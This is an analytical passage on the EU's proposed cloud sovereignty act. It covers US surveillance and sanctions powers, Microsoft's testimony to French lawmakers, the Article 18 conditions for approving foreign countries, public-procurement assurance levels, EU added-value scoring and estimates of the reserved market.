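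Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), she said that the CLOUD Act allows no automatic or mass access to content, and that a judge must first find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a serious and specific crime, such as terrorism or child abuse. She is right that a judge must find probable cause, but Richard's account does not require the crime to be serious, so any crime under US jurisdiction would qualify. The warrant requirement also protects only content. American authorities can obtain some customer records, such as account details, with a subpoena that no judge has approved.

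For a government customer, intelligence collection is probably a bigger worry than criminal warrants, because a European ministry is an unlikely suspect in an American criminal case but an obvious intelligence target. As Richard describes it, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers outside the United States. A special court reviews the general procedures every year but does not approve each target. The law covers information about foreign affairs as well as terrorism, so a trade ministry's negotiating papers could qualify.

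Richard also lists Executive Order 12333 among the rules that compel providers. The order mainly governs how US agencies collect intelligence abroad by their own means, and does not itself oblige any company to cooperate. It therefore adds little to the case against American ownership, since US agencies that tap cables can also tap a Dutch provider's.

### What Microsoft France told the Senate

The best-known evidence comes from a French Senate inquiry into public procurement, which questioned two Microsoft France executives on 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. The news site PPC Land reported that he could not. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through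 UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public customers, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA, a French site on artificial intelligence, quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that he and Pierre Lagarde, the technical director for the public sector, added that Microsoft would contest American demands.

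Carniaux described a legal duty and did not admit that Microsoft had ever handed over such data. De Bilbao later testified under oath that Microsoft has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority. Outsiders cannot check her statement, because secrecy rules prevent American companies from discussing individual intelligence orders.

Few companies could give the guarantee the senator asked for, since courts can compel almost any company to produce documents. But the Act requires something close to it from foreign-controlled providers even at level 2, where they must be unable to comply with foreign requests for data. In Annex III, the European Commission also tells auditors to look for evidence that the provider will inform the public body of any request and confirm that it has refused. A provider under an American gag order could not lawfully inform anyone.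 If auditors apply this requirement strictly, Carniaux's answer would count heavily against level 2 for any Microsoft service whose data the company can access.

### European companies under foreign orders

American jurisdiction can also cover European providers that have customers, staff or servers in the United States. Propp reports that the French provider OVHcloud publicly acknowledges complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. He also reports that Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data for a criminal case. He thinks that even European companies doing business in the United States might fail the proposed EU Act's requirements.

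The Commission anticipated part of this problem. From level 2 upwards, a European provider would have to separate itself legally, technically and organisationally from any subsidiary outside the EU. Auditors would check that the subsidiary has no access to customer data, cannot instruct staff in the EU to disclose it, and passes foreign government requests to the European company. These safeguards work if a foreign court sends its order to the subsidiary, but less well if the court claims authority over the European parent, which may comply to protect its foreign business.

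The objectors could make more of this difference in treatment. At level 3 the Act presumes that an American parent will pass on its government's orders, and the company cannot rebut this with evidence. A European company with a large American business only has to show that it has separated that business from the rest of the company. The Commission can reply that an American court has power over everything Amazon owns, including its shares in the European subsidiary, whereas a European provider can refuse an order and lose, at worst, its American business.

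Some governments already treat a change of owner as dangerous in itself. Propp reports that the Dutch government blocked an American company from buying the Dutch company that operates the country's national identity system, citing the CLOUD Act as a reason. Even if the servers and employees had stayed in the Netherlands, an American parent would have controlled them.

European governments have similar powers. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad, according to Propp. De Bilbao pointed to the EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation, under which an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce data wherever the data is stored. These examples weaken any claim that the CLOUD Act is uniquely aggressive. A Dutch ministry would find them less reassuring, because it can take a dispute with France to the EU's courts but has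 no comparable way to settle one with the United States.

### How sanctions can cut off a customer

When the US government sanctions a person, American companies generally may not provide that person with services without a licence. The Treasury Department publishes the name without a judge's prior approval, and each company must find and close the person's accounts. Because companies face penalties for serving a sanctioned person, they have a reason to cut off more than the law requires.

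In February 2025 the Trump administration began sanctioning officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over alleged war crimes in Gaza. Propp writes that the measures cut officials off from Visa, Mastercard, Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. Booking.com is an Amsterdam company with an American parent, so it fits the pattern the Commission fears.

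In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft answered that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his account while the court kept its contract. They leave open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. The answer matters less to a public buyer than it might seem, because in either case American sanctions determined who could use the court's email.

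Export controls can have a similar effect. On 12 June, nine days after the Commission published the Act, the US Commerce Department used them to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Irish law firm William Fry considers the suspension a concrete demonstration of the dependence that European policymakers had warned about. The episode concerned AI models rather than hosting, and the US government was not punishing a European customer, but it does show that the government can make a company withdraw a digital service at once.

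In none of these cases did the US government switch off a European government's cloud. They show that it has the power to do so and is willing to sanction officials of an international court based in an allied country, but they don't show how likely a larger cut-off is. The EU has the same kind of power. Propp notes that EU sanctions have led an American cloud provider to suspend a customer outside the EU at least once. He does not name the customer, but Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, in July 2025 fits the description.

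The EU already has laws meant to resist foreign orders. Its blocking statute is meant to counteract foreign sanctions, and the EU activated it in 2018 against American sanctions on Iran. The Data Act restricts transfers of non-personal data in response to foreign demands. Propp judges that neither has been notably effective. Such a prohibition leaves the foreign order in force, so the provider faces two conflicting legal demands, and an American parent company will usually worry more about its own government than about the EU.

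### What technical and legal safeguards can prevent

The objectors answer that safeguards can reduce these risks whoever owns the provider. In a paper on the Act, CMS accepts that ownership and jurisdiction matter, especially for highly sensitive work, but calls them "blunt – arguably ineffective" tools in a world of interconnected technology. The companies offer several measures that protect against different risks.

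Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but a provider that holds the keys can decrypt the data, and a court can order it to hand over readable files. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft never gives customers' encryption keys to the authorities. That promise offers little protection when Microsoft holds the keys, because it could hand over the decrypted data instead.

Keys that only the customer holds give much stronger protection, because a provider that receives a warrant for stored backups can then deliver only unreadable data. But most cloud services do more than store files, and the provider's machines normally have to decrypt data to search a database, edit a shared document or run an AI model. Special chips can shield the data during this work, although the customer then has to trust the chip's maker and the provider's software. Even perfect encryption would not hide who used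 the service and when, or stop the provider from closing the account.

Customer-held encryption keys may not satisfy an auditor either. Under Annex III, a foreign-controlled provider should be unable to comply with a request for customer data "including encrypted data". Read literally, the provider fails if its parent could obtain the encrypted files, even if nobody in the United States could read them. The drafters may have feared that someone would break the encryption later. But the wording disregards the best technical safeguard available, and the objectors have a good case for changing it at level 2.

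By challenging an order legally, a provider can narrow it, delay it or persuade a prosecutor to ask the customer instead. Microsoft says it contests every demand that is vague, excessive or in conflict with another country's law. Carniaux admitted that a challenge cannot guarantee the result. Challenges also help little against sanctions, since the company must normally comply while its challenge is pending.

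Microsoft says that European employees control operations and access in its Sovereign Public Cloud and that customers control the encryption, according to BornCity's blog post *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Local operation of this kind makes it harder for engineers in the United States to open files unnoticed. But the US parent company still owns the European company and writes its software, so an order to the parent may still reach the service.

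Some providers also offer installations with no connection to their other systems. Google Cloud's public affairs director in France, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, testified alongside de Bilbao that these are popular in defence and finance. A disconnected installation prevents remote access and would keep running at first if sanctions were imposed. But the customer would still need security updates and new versions from the American supplier, and without them the system would slowly become unsafe.

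The most thorough arrangement gives the whole operation to an independent European company. In France, the telephone company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini created Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology on machines physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft owns no shares in Bleu and does not control its operations. The defence company Thales controls a similar venture, S3NS, which uses Google's technology and gives Google an observer's seat but no vote or veto. In December 2025 S3NS obtained a SecNumCloud certificate for its infrastructure, platform and container services, but not yet for ready-made software.

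Under these arrangements, a CLOUD Act demand to Microsoft or Google should produce nothing, because neither company has the data or controls the operator. Washington could still stop the supply of updates. Bleu and S3NS give the objectors' case only limited support, because they protect data by taking control away from the American company. They are good evidence that Europe can use American technology safely, which level 3 already allows, but not that American control is harmless. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that hyperscalers' current services will probably fit levels 1 and 2 and that level 3 may require ring-fenced or hybrid models. For an American company without an approval, such a model would work only if someone else controlled it.

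De Lescazes said that France's SecNumCloud rules exclude Google Cloud by design because it is American by nationality and capital. He said Google dislikes being excluded from the market for sensitive data but has accepted it.

The Act could also test a provider's exposure to foreign law directly, regardless of who owns it. The French bill that Richard examined took this approach, requiring public buyers to write contracts that rule out any foreign law that could force the provider to hand over data. Richard warned that the bill would indirectly exclude non-European companies and might amount to discrimination by nationality, and her committee limited it to sensitive data. This kind of test would be fairer than an ownership test because it would treat OVHcloud's exposure to Canadian law the same as Microsoft's exposure to American law. But it would help American companies very little, since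 they are exposed to American law by definition, and it might also exclude some European providers.

### The six conditions of Article 18

Article 18 looks at the foreign law itself. It would let the Commission approve a country, after which providers controlled from that country could undergo an audit for level 3. The country must meet all six conditions:

1. It has a relevant adequacy decision, which is a Commission finding that it protects personal data about as well as the EU does.
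2. It has no measures that let it control a provider in ways that conflict with the Data Act's rules on lawful access to non-personal data.
3. It has no measures that compel a provider to degrade or disrupt a service, or to apply sanctions or embargoes, unless those are legitimate under EU or national law.
4. It has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technologies and services.
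5. It keeps its market open to EU cloud providers.
6. It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts for cloud services.

A country that meets all six conditions has no right to approval, because the article provides that the Commission "may" adopt a decision. The article sets no deadline and no procedure for a country or company to apply. A committee of national officials would vote on each approval, but Parliament would have no veto. If an approved country stopped meeting a condition, the Commission would have to repeal, amend or suspend its decision.

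Approving a country would only make its providers eligible for the audit. Each provider would still have to prove its own safeguards, and the approval would not help it at level 4.

Recital 61, which explains the article, sets a stricter standard, under which a country's safeguards must ensure that there is "no risk" of unauthorised access or possible disruption. No country, including any member state, could prove that about its own laws. Under the recital, the Commission should also check whether an adequacy decision covers the whole country or only certain sectors or certified organisations. This seems to have been written with the United States in mind, since the Data Privacy Framework covers only companies that have certified themselves under it.

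### Testing four countries

The Commission has not approved any country because the Act is not yet law. The table applies the conditions as proposed. "Settled" means the answer is clear from public facts and the proposal's wording, and "judgement" means the Commission could reasonably decide either way.

| Condition | United States | United Kingdom | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | Judgement: exists, but covers only certified companies | Settled: yes | Settled: yes, for the private sector | Settled: no |
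| No conflicting access powers | Judgement: probably fails | Judgement: could pass | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: almost certainly fails |
| No power to force disruption or sanctions | Settled: fails | Judgement: depends on how strictly the Commission reads it | Judgement: depends on how strictly the Commission reads it | Judgement: almost certainly fails |
| No barrier to current technology | Judgement: doubtful | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: doubtful |
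| Open cloud market | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: probably passes | Settled: fails |
| Equivalent access to public contracts | Judgement: disputed | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: probably passes | Judgement: probably fails |

The United States has an adequacy decision, adopted in 2023, but its limited scope gives the Commission a reason to hesitate over approving the country. The decision may also not last, since the EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the US, in 2015 and 2020. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who chaired the hearing with de Bilbao, lost a challenge to the current one in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and then appealed.

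The condition on access powers is awkward for the Commission. Where no international agreement applies, the Data Act accepts a foreign demand only if the foreign legal system requires it to be reasoned, proportionate and specific. That system must also let a court review objections and consider the provider's duties under EU law. A CLOUD Act warrant might pass that test. Orders under section 702 are harder to defend, because no judge approves the individual targets. Yet in 2023 the Commission accepted American surveillance law, with new safeguards, as good enough for personal data. It would have to explain why the same law is unacceptable for non-personal data, which are usually less sensitive for individuals. It could answer that a ministry's secrets need protection even when they contain no personal data.

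The condition on sanctions is the clearest obstacle, because American law obliges American companies to apply sanctions that the EU rejects, such as those against the International Criminal Court. Propp concludes that this condition "could still block" American companies even with the adequacy decision. The condition's wording supports the firmer conclusion that the United States fails unless it exempts services in Europe from its sanctions by law or binding agreement. The conditions are cumulative, so meeting the others would not compensate.

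The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also makes it doubtful that the United States meets the condition on technology. The market condition looks easier to meet, since European cloud companies can generally sell there. Access to public contracts is more disputed. Propp points out that foreign companies can qualify for the highest security level of FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, but cannot reach the top level of the EU's scale. For classified work, the United States restricts foreign-owned contractors but can accept arrangements in which American citizens approved by the government exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. The Act offers no comparable arrangement to owners from countries the Commission has not approved.

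Propp also suggests that American companies may have trouble at level 1, because US law on reporting cyber incidents might require them to report software flaws that nobody has exploited. This seems a weaker point, since incident reports concern attacks that have happened, while the Act is aimed at reports of flaws not yet known to have been exploited.

**The United Kingdom** has an adequacy decision, which the Commission renewed in December 2025, but its access powers are broad. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can order companies, including some abroad, to hand over communications or remove encryption they have applied. Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users in February 2025, after reports that it had received such an order. A senior judge must approve these orders, which helps the British case, and the Commission has already accepted British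 surveillance law for personal data.

Sanctions are also a problem for the United Kingdom, at least on paper. Britain has had its own sanctions law since it left the EU, and British companies must obey it abroad. Most, but not all, of its listings match the EU's. If the condition prohibits any power to impose sanctions that the EU does not share, every country with an independent foreign policy fails. If it prohibits only sanctions now in force that conflict with European law, Britain could pass this year and fail next year because of one new listing. The Commission would probably have to read the condition loosely to approve any country, which would make it harder to justify a strict reading for the United States.

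**Japan** has the best prospects of the four. Its adequacy decision dates from 2019 and covers private companies in general. The Commission found then that Japanese agencies could obtain information for national security only from open sources or by voluntary disclosure, so Japan had no counterpart to section 702. A 2025 cyber defence law has since allowed the Japanese government to collect some communications data without consent, and the Commission would have to examine it. Japan also imposes sanctions, mostly in line with the other G7 countries. Its government has bought cloud services from foreign companies, including the American hyperscalers, which suggests that the conditions on market access would cause little trouble.

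**China** has no adequacy decision, so it does not qualify. Richard notes that China's national intelligence law requires citizens and companies to support the intelligence services inside and outside the country. Foreign cloud companies have generally had to work through Chinese operators, which is why Chinese companies run the local services of Amazon and Microsoft. Article 18 would count such a restriction against China, although at level 3 the EU would impose a rather similar one on American companies in part of its own public-sector market.

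### From companies to countries

Under Article 18, Level 3 is open in principle to some non-European providers, and a Japanese-owned one might qualify, which answers one version of the discrimination charge. The test also addresses the source of the problem more directly than a blanket ban on foreign owners would. If the danger is that a government can give orders to a company, it makes sense to examine that government's laws, which the company cannot change.

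For American companies, the article changes the basis of the discrimination without removing it. An American provider with excellent safeguards fails because of a US law, while a Japanese competitor with the same safeguards could pass. The Commission would have to rely on auditors to judge the Japanese company's technical protections, as it already does for American companies at level 2. The objectors can fairly ask why such an audit could never be enough for an American company at level 3. The best reply is that safeguards are more reliable when no home government can override them. That is reasonable for files that would do grave harm if they leaked, but less so as governments apply level 3 to less sensitive work.

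The conditions on open markets and public contracts are hard to defend as security measures. A country could have exemplary data access laws and no power to disrupt services, yet be refused approval because it reserves some public contracts for its own companies, which doesn't make its providers any more dangerous to a European ministry. The conditions give the EU bargaining power over market access, which may be worth having, but they also support the objectors' suspicion that the Act protects European industry as well as public order. Whether trade law allows a measure to serve both aims is a separate question.

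The route would also treat friendly countries differently. Australia, whose Tech Council signed the joint letter against the Act, has no adequacy decision, so an Australian-owned provider would fail the first condition before anyone examined Australia's powers over cloud companies. A country can wait years for an adequacy decision, which concerns personal data and is of little use in judging whether that country's government could shut down a service.

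Approval would also be a less stable basis for level 3 than ownership by a European company. If the Court of Justice annulled a country's adequacy decision, the Commission would have to amend, suspend or repeal the approval, and every provider from that country could lose level 3 together. Article 18 provides no transition period for their customers. A cautious public buyer, such as a justice ministry, might therefore prefer a European provider even after an approval, because a foreign provider could lose level 3 before the buyer had moved its files to another cloud.

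## What public buyers would have to do and how much of the market it affects

A foreign provider would lose business because of the assurance levels only where a public body has to buy at a level the provider cannot reach. When Virkkunen presented the bill, she said that most public services would need level 1 or 2 and that the upper two levels concern "extremely critical areas", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The Act does not set these proportions. They would depend on assessments that 27 governments have yet to make, under articles that leave much open to interpretation.

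### Deciding what affects public order

Article 29 of the text circulated by the Council of the European Union would give each government a year from the Act's entry into force to identify the public activities that rely on cloud services and "contribute to the preservation of public order". The government would assign each activity level 2, 3 or 4 and repeat the exercise at least every two years. The EU institutions would do the same for their own activities. Governments and institutions would have to consider how sensitive and extensive the data are, what harm would follow if a foreign government or company obtained them in breach of EU law, and what would happen if the service stopped.

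The activity must also belong to one of the fields the article lists, which are national and internal security, the external border, defence, justice, law enforcement and every sector in NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. NIS2 covers energy, transport, health, drinking water, food, waste management and public administration itself, so the list excludes little of what a government does. Which activities qualify therefore depends almost entirely on the words about public order, which the Act does not define. One government could decide that a hospital's patient records contribute to public order but its payroll system does not. Another could include both, because a hospital cannot operate for long without paying its staff.

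The Commission would reduce these differences by adopting a methodology and templates. The methodology must explain how governments should use the highest level for their most critical activities, including defence. Within three months of an assessment, each government would send in its results and indicate where it had departed from the methodology. If the Commission found a level inappropriate, it could set a different one through an implementing act, a detailed rule that a committee of national officials votes on. A qualified majority of governments could block the act, but the government concerned could not block it alone, and Parliament would have no vote. However, Recital 85 describes a power to set a contracting authority's level as delegated, which would give Parliament a veto, so the drafters may not have settled the point. The Commission could presumably lower a level as well as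 raise it, because a level that is too high is also inappropriate.

It is less clear whether the Commission could add an activity that a government had left out. Its power applies to the level "identified for the public sector activity", and an activity left off the list has no level. A government that wanted to keep its American suppliers could therefore list only a few activities. The Commission might then tighten the methodology, but governments may depart from that too, as long as they report it.

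Suppose a government assigns level 2 to its police records, which an American-owned company hosts, and the Commission then replaces level 2 with level 3. Under Article 29, the government must move the records to another provider within a "reasonable transition period" of at most 12 months. Yet the Commission's impact assessment says that none of its measures obliges an authority to move an existing service, and that only authorities make such decisions. The assessment also describes a review every four years rather than two, so it may reflect an earlier, milder version of the article. Under Article 29, a foreign provider could lose an existing customer, whereas under the milder version it could lose only the chance of a new contract.

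The timetable would be tight for everyone. Governments would have to finish their first assessments by the day the Act begins to apply, before any provider could have its level formally recognised. To gain that recognition, a provider would then need an audit, followed by an official review that can take 120 days or more. In the annexes to its impact assessment, the European Commission assumes that only about 30 providers would pass an audit in the first year. Some public bodies might therefore have to leave their current provider while they had few others to choose from.

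### What each body could buy

Once the assessment is complete, Article 30 would limit what each public body may buy. A body with no listed activities would have to use level 1 services, while a body with listed activities could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4. These duties would apply whatever the contract is worth, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the Belgian law firm Eubelius. A village council would need a level 1 provider even for a website that costs €40 a month, whereas EU procurement law normally applies only to contracts above certain values.

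Eubelius notes that the rules leave out "public undertakings" in the utilities sector, such as many state-owned energy companies. To illustrate the levels, the Commission describes an imaginary public water company that could run its payroll and billing at level 1 but would need a higher level for its water monitoring and early-warning systems. Depending on its legal form, that company might not be covered by Article 30.

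For the bodies it covers, the article's wording differs from the Commission's explanation in two ways, with opposite effects. The first is that the upper levels apply to contracting authorities "whose activities have been identified", not just to those activities. If a justice ministry's court files are on the list, the ministry would apparently need level 2 or higher for everything it buys, including its meeting-room booking system. The Commission writes in the impact assessment that it is targeting critical uses, not whole authorities, but a court would start from the article. This reading would shrink the part of the market where level 1 is enough, so foreign providers would gain from clearer wording.

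The other difference would help foreign providers, because the article requires the ministry to buy level "2, 3 or 4" without saying that the level must match the one the government assigned. Under that wording, a ministry whose court files need level 3 could buy a level 2 service from the Irish subsidiary of an American hyperscaler. Courts would probably reject this reading, because recital 64 refers to "the appropriate level of assurance" and because assigning different levels would otherwise have little point.

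A buyer may disregard the required level in exceptional and justified cases. It can do so if no recognised service can do the job and no reasonable alternative exists, provided that it did not write the tender narrowly to produce that result. It can also do so if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would mean buying at "disproportionate cost". The Act does not define that term. Eubelius contrasts this with the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which presumes that a cost difference of more than 25% is disproportionate. Eubelius also expects the chosen provider's competitors to challenge buyers that use these exceptions.

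An American provider excluded from level 3 could still sell to public buyers through these exceptions. If the justice ministry wanted software that transcribes hearings in eight languages and only a hyperscaler sold it, the ministry could buy it. With about 30 audited providers in the first year, this might happen often at first. But the exceptions apply to the rules on buying, and the 12-month limit on migration has none. A ministry might therefore be free to buy a new service from an American company while having to move an old one away from the same company.

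### Private companies in critical sectors

Under Article 31, private companies in the more critical NIS2 sectors "may" carry out assessments like those of governments. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives energy, transport, banking and healthcare as examples. A bank can already assess its cloud provider, so this permission changes little by itself. The Commission may also publish guidance for these companies.

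The next paragraph could change much more, because it would let the Commission oblige companies in these sectors to carry out assessments and take the risk mitigation measures it specifies. The Commission could do this through a delegated act if "specific circumstances" justify it, after consulting the governments. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) highlights this power in its opening summary for clients. The provision doesn't list a change of provider among the possible measures, but it doesn't rule one out either. If the Commission required level 3 for payment systems, a bank that runs them with an American-owned provider would have to switch providers.

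Parliament or the Council could block such an act within two months, or five if either asks for more time, and either could revoke the power at any point. Under the EU treaties, delegated acts may deal only with the non-essential elements of a law. Forcing thousands of private companies to drop foreign suppliers looks like an essential choice that legislators should make, and the Court of Justice might annul an act that went so far. An act that required only the assessments would be much safer legally, though it might still push cautious companies towards European providers.

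The Commission estimates that 25,600 private companies operate in these sectors. Its impact assessment is inconsistent about whether they must consider foreign control in their risk assessments. They "are encouraged" to do so in one passage but "will have to" in an annex. Article 31 follows the softer wording for now.

Even without a delegated act, the Commission expects the rules for public buyers to influence private customers. In recital 66 it writes that companies in regulated industries tend to mirror what public authorities require, and that this contributes to "broader market realignment over time". A bank that copies its government's requirements is making a commercial decision, which an American provider could hardly call discriminatory. But the recital shows that the Commission sees the effect on private demand as a reason for the rules.

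### Points for European technology

Besides the levels, which determine who may bid, Article 32 affects who wins by requiring buyers of "innovative cloud computing services and AI systems" to give points for EU added value. Recital 67 leaves out the word "innovative", and without it the criterion would cover all cloud purchases. The impact assessment supports the narrower scope, because it describes the criterion as meant for services that are not off the shelf, standardised or commercially available. On that reading, a city buying ordinary storage or an office suite would not apply it.

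Buyers would have to judge how far the bidder strengthens the EU's digital supply chain, for example by using software or hardware designed or made there, and how far it incorporates technology developed in the EU, including the results of EU-funded research. They would also consider whether the innovation behind the service contributes to secure supply and a European cloud industry. They would check whether the main computing, storage and networking hardware comes from the EU, as far as the market allows, or otherwise from a third country that contributes to the same aims.

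The criteria don't refer to the bidder's owner, so a foreign-owned company can earn the points. The Irish subsidiary could score for software that its engineers write in Dublin, and for processors that the American company Intel makes at its Irish factory. The Dutch company from the earlier example might lose points for the American program it runs. But the criteria must be linked to the contract, which in EU procurement law normally rules out points for a company's general policies. A hyperscaler could not expect credit for billions invested in European data centres unrelated to the service on offer. Because most hyperscalers develop their main products in the United States, they would probably score lower on average.

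The annexes show that an earlier draft would have rewarded technology that did not come from a country on which the EU depends too heavily, with a threshold of 50%. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, asked why the criterion was not "within the EU", and the Commission rewrote it to favour EU technology. Under the earlier draft, a Korean or Canadian component could have scored as well as a French one. The revision removed the advantage that suppliers from other friendly countries would have had over American rivals.

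According to recital 67, buyers "could consider" a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for EU added value. Suppose that the justice ministry uses that maximum in a tender for its transcription system, which needs level 2. It gives 60 points for technical quality and 45 for price, where the cheapest bid gets all 45 and a dearer one gets proportionally fewer:

| | Irish subsidiary | Dutch company |
|---|---|---|
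| Price | €8 million | €10 million |
| Points for price (of 45) | 45 | 36 |
| Points for technical quality (of 60) | 54 | 50 |
| Total before EU added value (of 105) | 99 | 86 |
| Points for EU added value (of 15) | 0 | 15 |
| Final total (of 120) | 99 | 101 |

The Dutch company wins even though its bid is 25% more expensive and technically weaker. To beat a bid with all the added-value points, a bid with none must lead by more than 15 points on the other 105. The Irish subsidiary leads by only 13.

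The example is deliberately extreme. If the subsidiary earned three of the 15 points for its work in Dublin, it would win by 102 to 101. The outcome depends on the gap between the two scores for EU added value, which may be small when both companies run American chips and open-source software.

If the two bids were technically equal and the Dutch company again had all 15 added-value points and the subsidiary none, the Dutch company could charge almost 50% more and still win. With 70 points for price instead of 45, the margin would fall to about 27%. The recital's limit therefore does not cap the extra price a buyer might pay for European technology, because that depends on how the buyer weighs and scores the other criteria.

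Article 32 requires the criterion to be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract", and recital 67 gives the same assurance. Eubelius objects that even a small weighting can decide an award, because a buyer cannot know in advance how far apart the bids will be. This is correct, since any criterion that carries points can change the winner in a close contest and would be useless if it couldn't. The Commission's assurance holds only if "not decisive" means that European technology cannot win a contract for an otherwise poor bid.

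The wording does not make clear how much weight buyers may give the criterion, which leaves them open to legal challenge. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the weighting as capped, but Article 32 sets no maximum, and the figure of 15 appears only as a suggestion in a recital. A buyer could try 25 points and argue that the criterion was still ancillary. The Irish subsidiary could take the ministry to court after losing by 99 to 101 and argue that the criterion had plainly been decisive.

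### Small companies and open-source software

Article 33 requires governments to report every year on how they buy innovative cloud and AI services. They must also "pursue as objective" that at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement goes to innovative small and medium-sized companies. Recital 68 applies the 25% more narrowly, only to procurement of innovation. There is no penalty for missing the target. The companies don't have to be European, although the article also calls for buyers to promote contact with "European SMEs and start-ups". Purchases from a small company that resells an American hyperscaler's service would count towards the target.

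Article 41 has the heading "Promoting open source solutions and open source first". Jones Day calls this principle a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. But the article only obliges governments to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking account of security, function, total cost and other objective factors. A ministry could still legally buy a proprietary product if it preferred one. Recital 84 mentions "obligations to conduct an open-source assessment", but no article contains such an obligation, so the phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft.

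Preferring open-source software is different from preferring European suppliers. Red Hat, one of the largest sellers of open-source software to companies and governments, belongs to the American company IBM, while Germany's SAP sells mainly proprietary products. Microsoft might lose some sales of office software under the article, but because of the software's licence rather than the company's nationality.

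### How much spending each level could cover

The Commission estimates that levels 3 and 4 would reserve €4.48 billion of business for EU-controlled providers in 2030. It started from a forecast that customers in the EU will spend €320 billion that year on "public cloud" services, meaning those open to any customer. It then assumed that the public sector accounts for 14% of demand and that 10% of public needs require the two upper levels. Lower and higher assumptions about growth and the public share give €2.5 billion and €6.24 billion.

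It did not publish the same calculation for each level, but it did assume a split of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. Applying that split to its forecasts gives these amounts, in billions of euros. The last column applies it to the contract awards for cloud and AI that public buyers in the EU published in 2024:

| | Assumed share | 2030, low | 2030, central | 2030, high | Awards published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
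| Level 1 | 70% | 17.5 | 31.4 | 43.7 | 6.4 |
| Level 2 | 20% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 1.8 |
| Level 3 | 9% | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Level 4 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All public buyers | 100% | 25.0 | 44.8 | 62.4 | 9.2 |

The split rests on limited evidence. The Commission discussed it with three public authorities, which represented about 200 of an estimated 6,400 contracting authorities in the most critical sectors. It also drew on SecNumCloud, France's national scheme. The scheme's designers thought that about 10% of public uses need more protection than it offers, and that it suits a fifth to a quarter of the rest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked the Commission to discuss how representative these assumptions were, and the Commission added a clarifying sentence in response. According to an annex, member states have reported about 10% of their services as highly critical, which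 gives some further support to the figure for the upper levels.

The percentages are also shares of uses rather than of spending, but the Commission applies them to spending as if every use cost the same to host. If each use at levels 3 and 4 cost twice as much as the others, the reserved share of spending would rise from 10% to 18%, or about €8.1 billion in the central forecast.

The figures for 2024 are lower partly because the Commission's contractors searched published information technology awards for the words "cloud" and "AI", which misses small contracts and cloud services bought as part of something else. The search also catches AI projects that involve little cloud computing, and many of the contracts run for several years. Still, public spending would have to grow by about 30% a year to get from €9.2 billion in 2024 to €44.8 billion in 2030. The value of awards grew faster than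 that on average between 2021 and 2024, but it fell by a quarter in 2024. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of €1 billion to €6 billion a year for the reserved market.

Not all of this would come out of American companies' current sales. The Commission estimates that 70% of the public sector's computer systems still run on its own premises. The companies it consulted about sovereign services all said they were counting on large critical systems that are not yet in the cloud, and expected to earn new income rather than replace existing sales. If they are right, foreign providers would mostly lose future growth. They could still lose current contracts because of the 12-month limit on migration, as in the case of the police records.

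Foreign providers would not automatically keep the remaining 90% either. The Commission writes that they could still qualify for it, and counts 59 non-EU providers that could reach level 1 or 2. But it also expects EU providers to find the requirements easier to meet, "giving them a competitive edge". That edge would matter most at level 2, where a foreign-controlled company has to prove that its owner cannot interfere. If auditors refused to accept such proof from American subsidiaries, the share of public demand closed to them would triple from 10% (levels 3 and 4) to 30%, or €13.4 billion in the central forecast.

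On paper, the objective for small companies would affect a similar amount. A quarter of €44.8 billion is €11.2 billion, far more than the upper levels would reserve. But the objective is only a target, and resellers of American services can help to meet it, so it is much less of a barrier.

### Gradual closure or the status quo

CCIA Europe predicts that the Act would close the market progressively. This prediction is about how the restrictions would grow, so the initial size of levels 3 and 4 does not refute it. The Act would allow the restrictions to grow, because governments would reassess their activities every two years, and the Commission could raise the levels that governments choose, change the criteria for each level and extend the rules to private companies.

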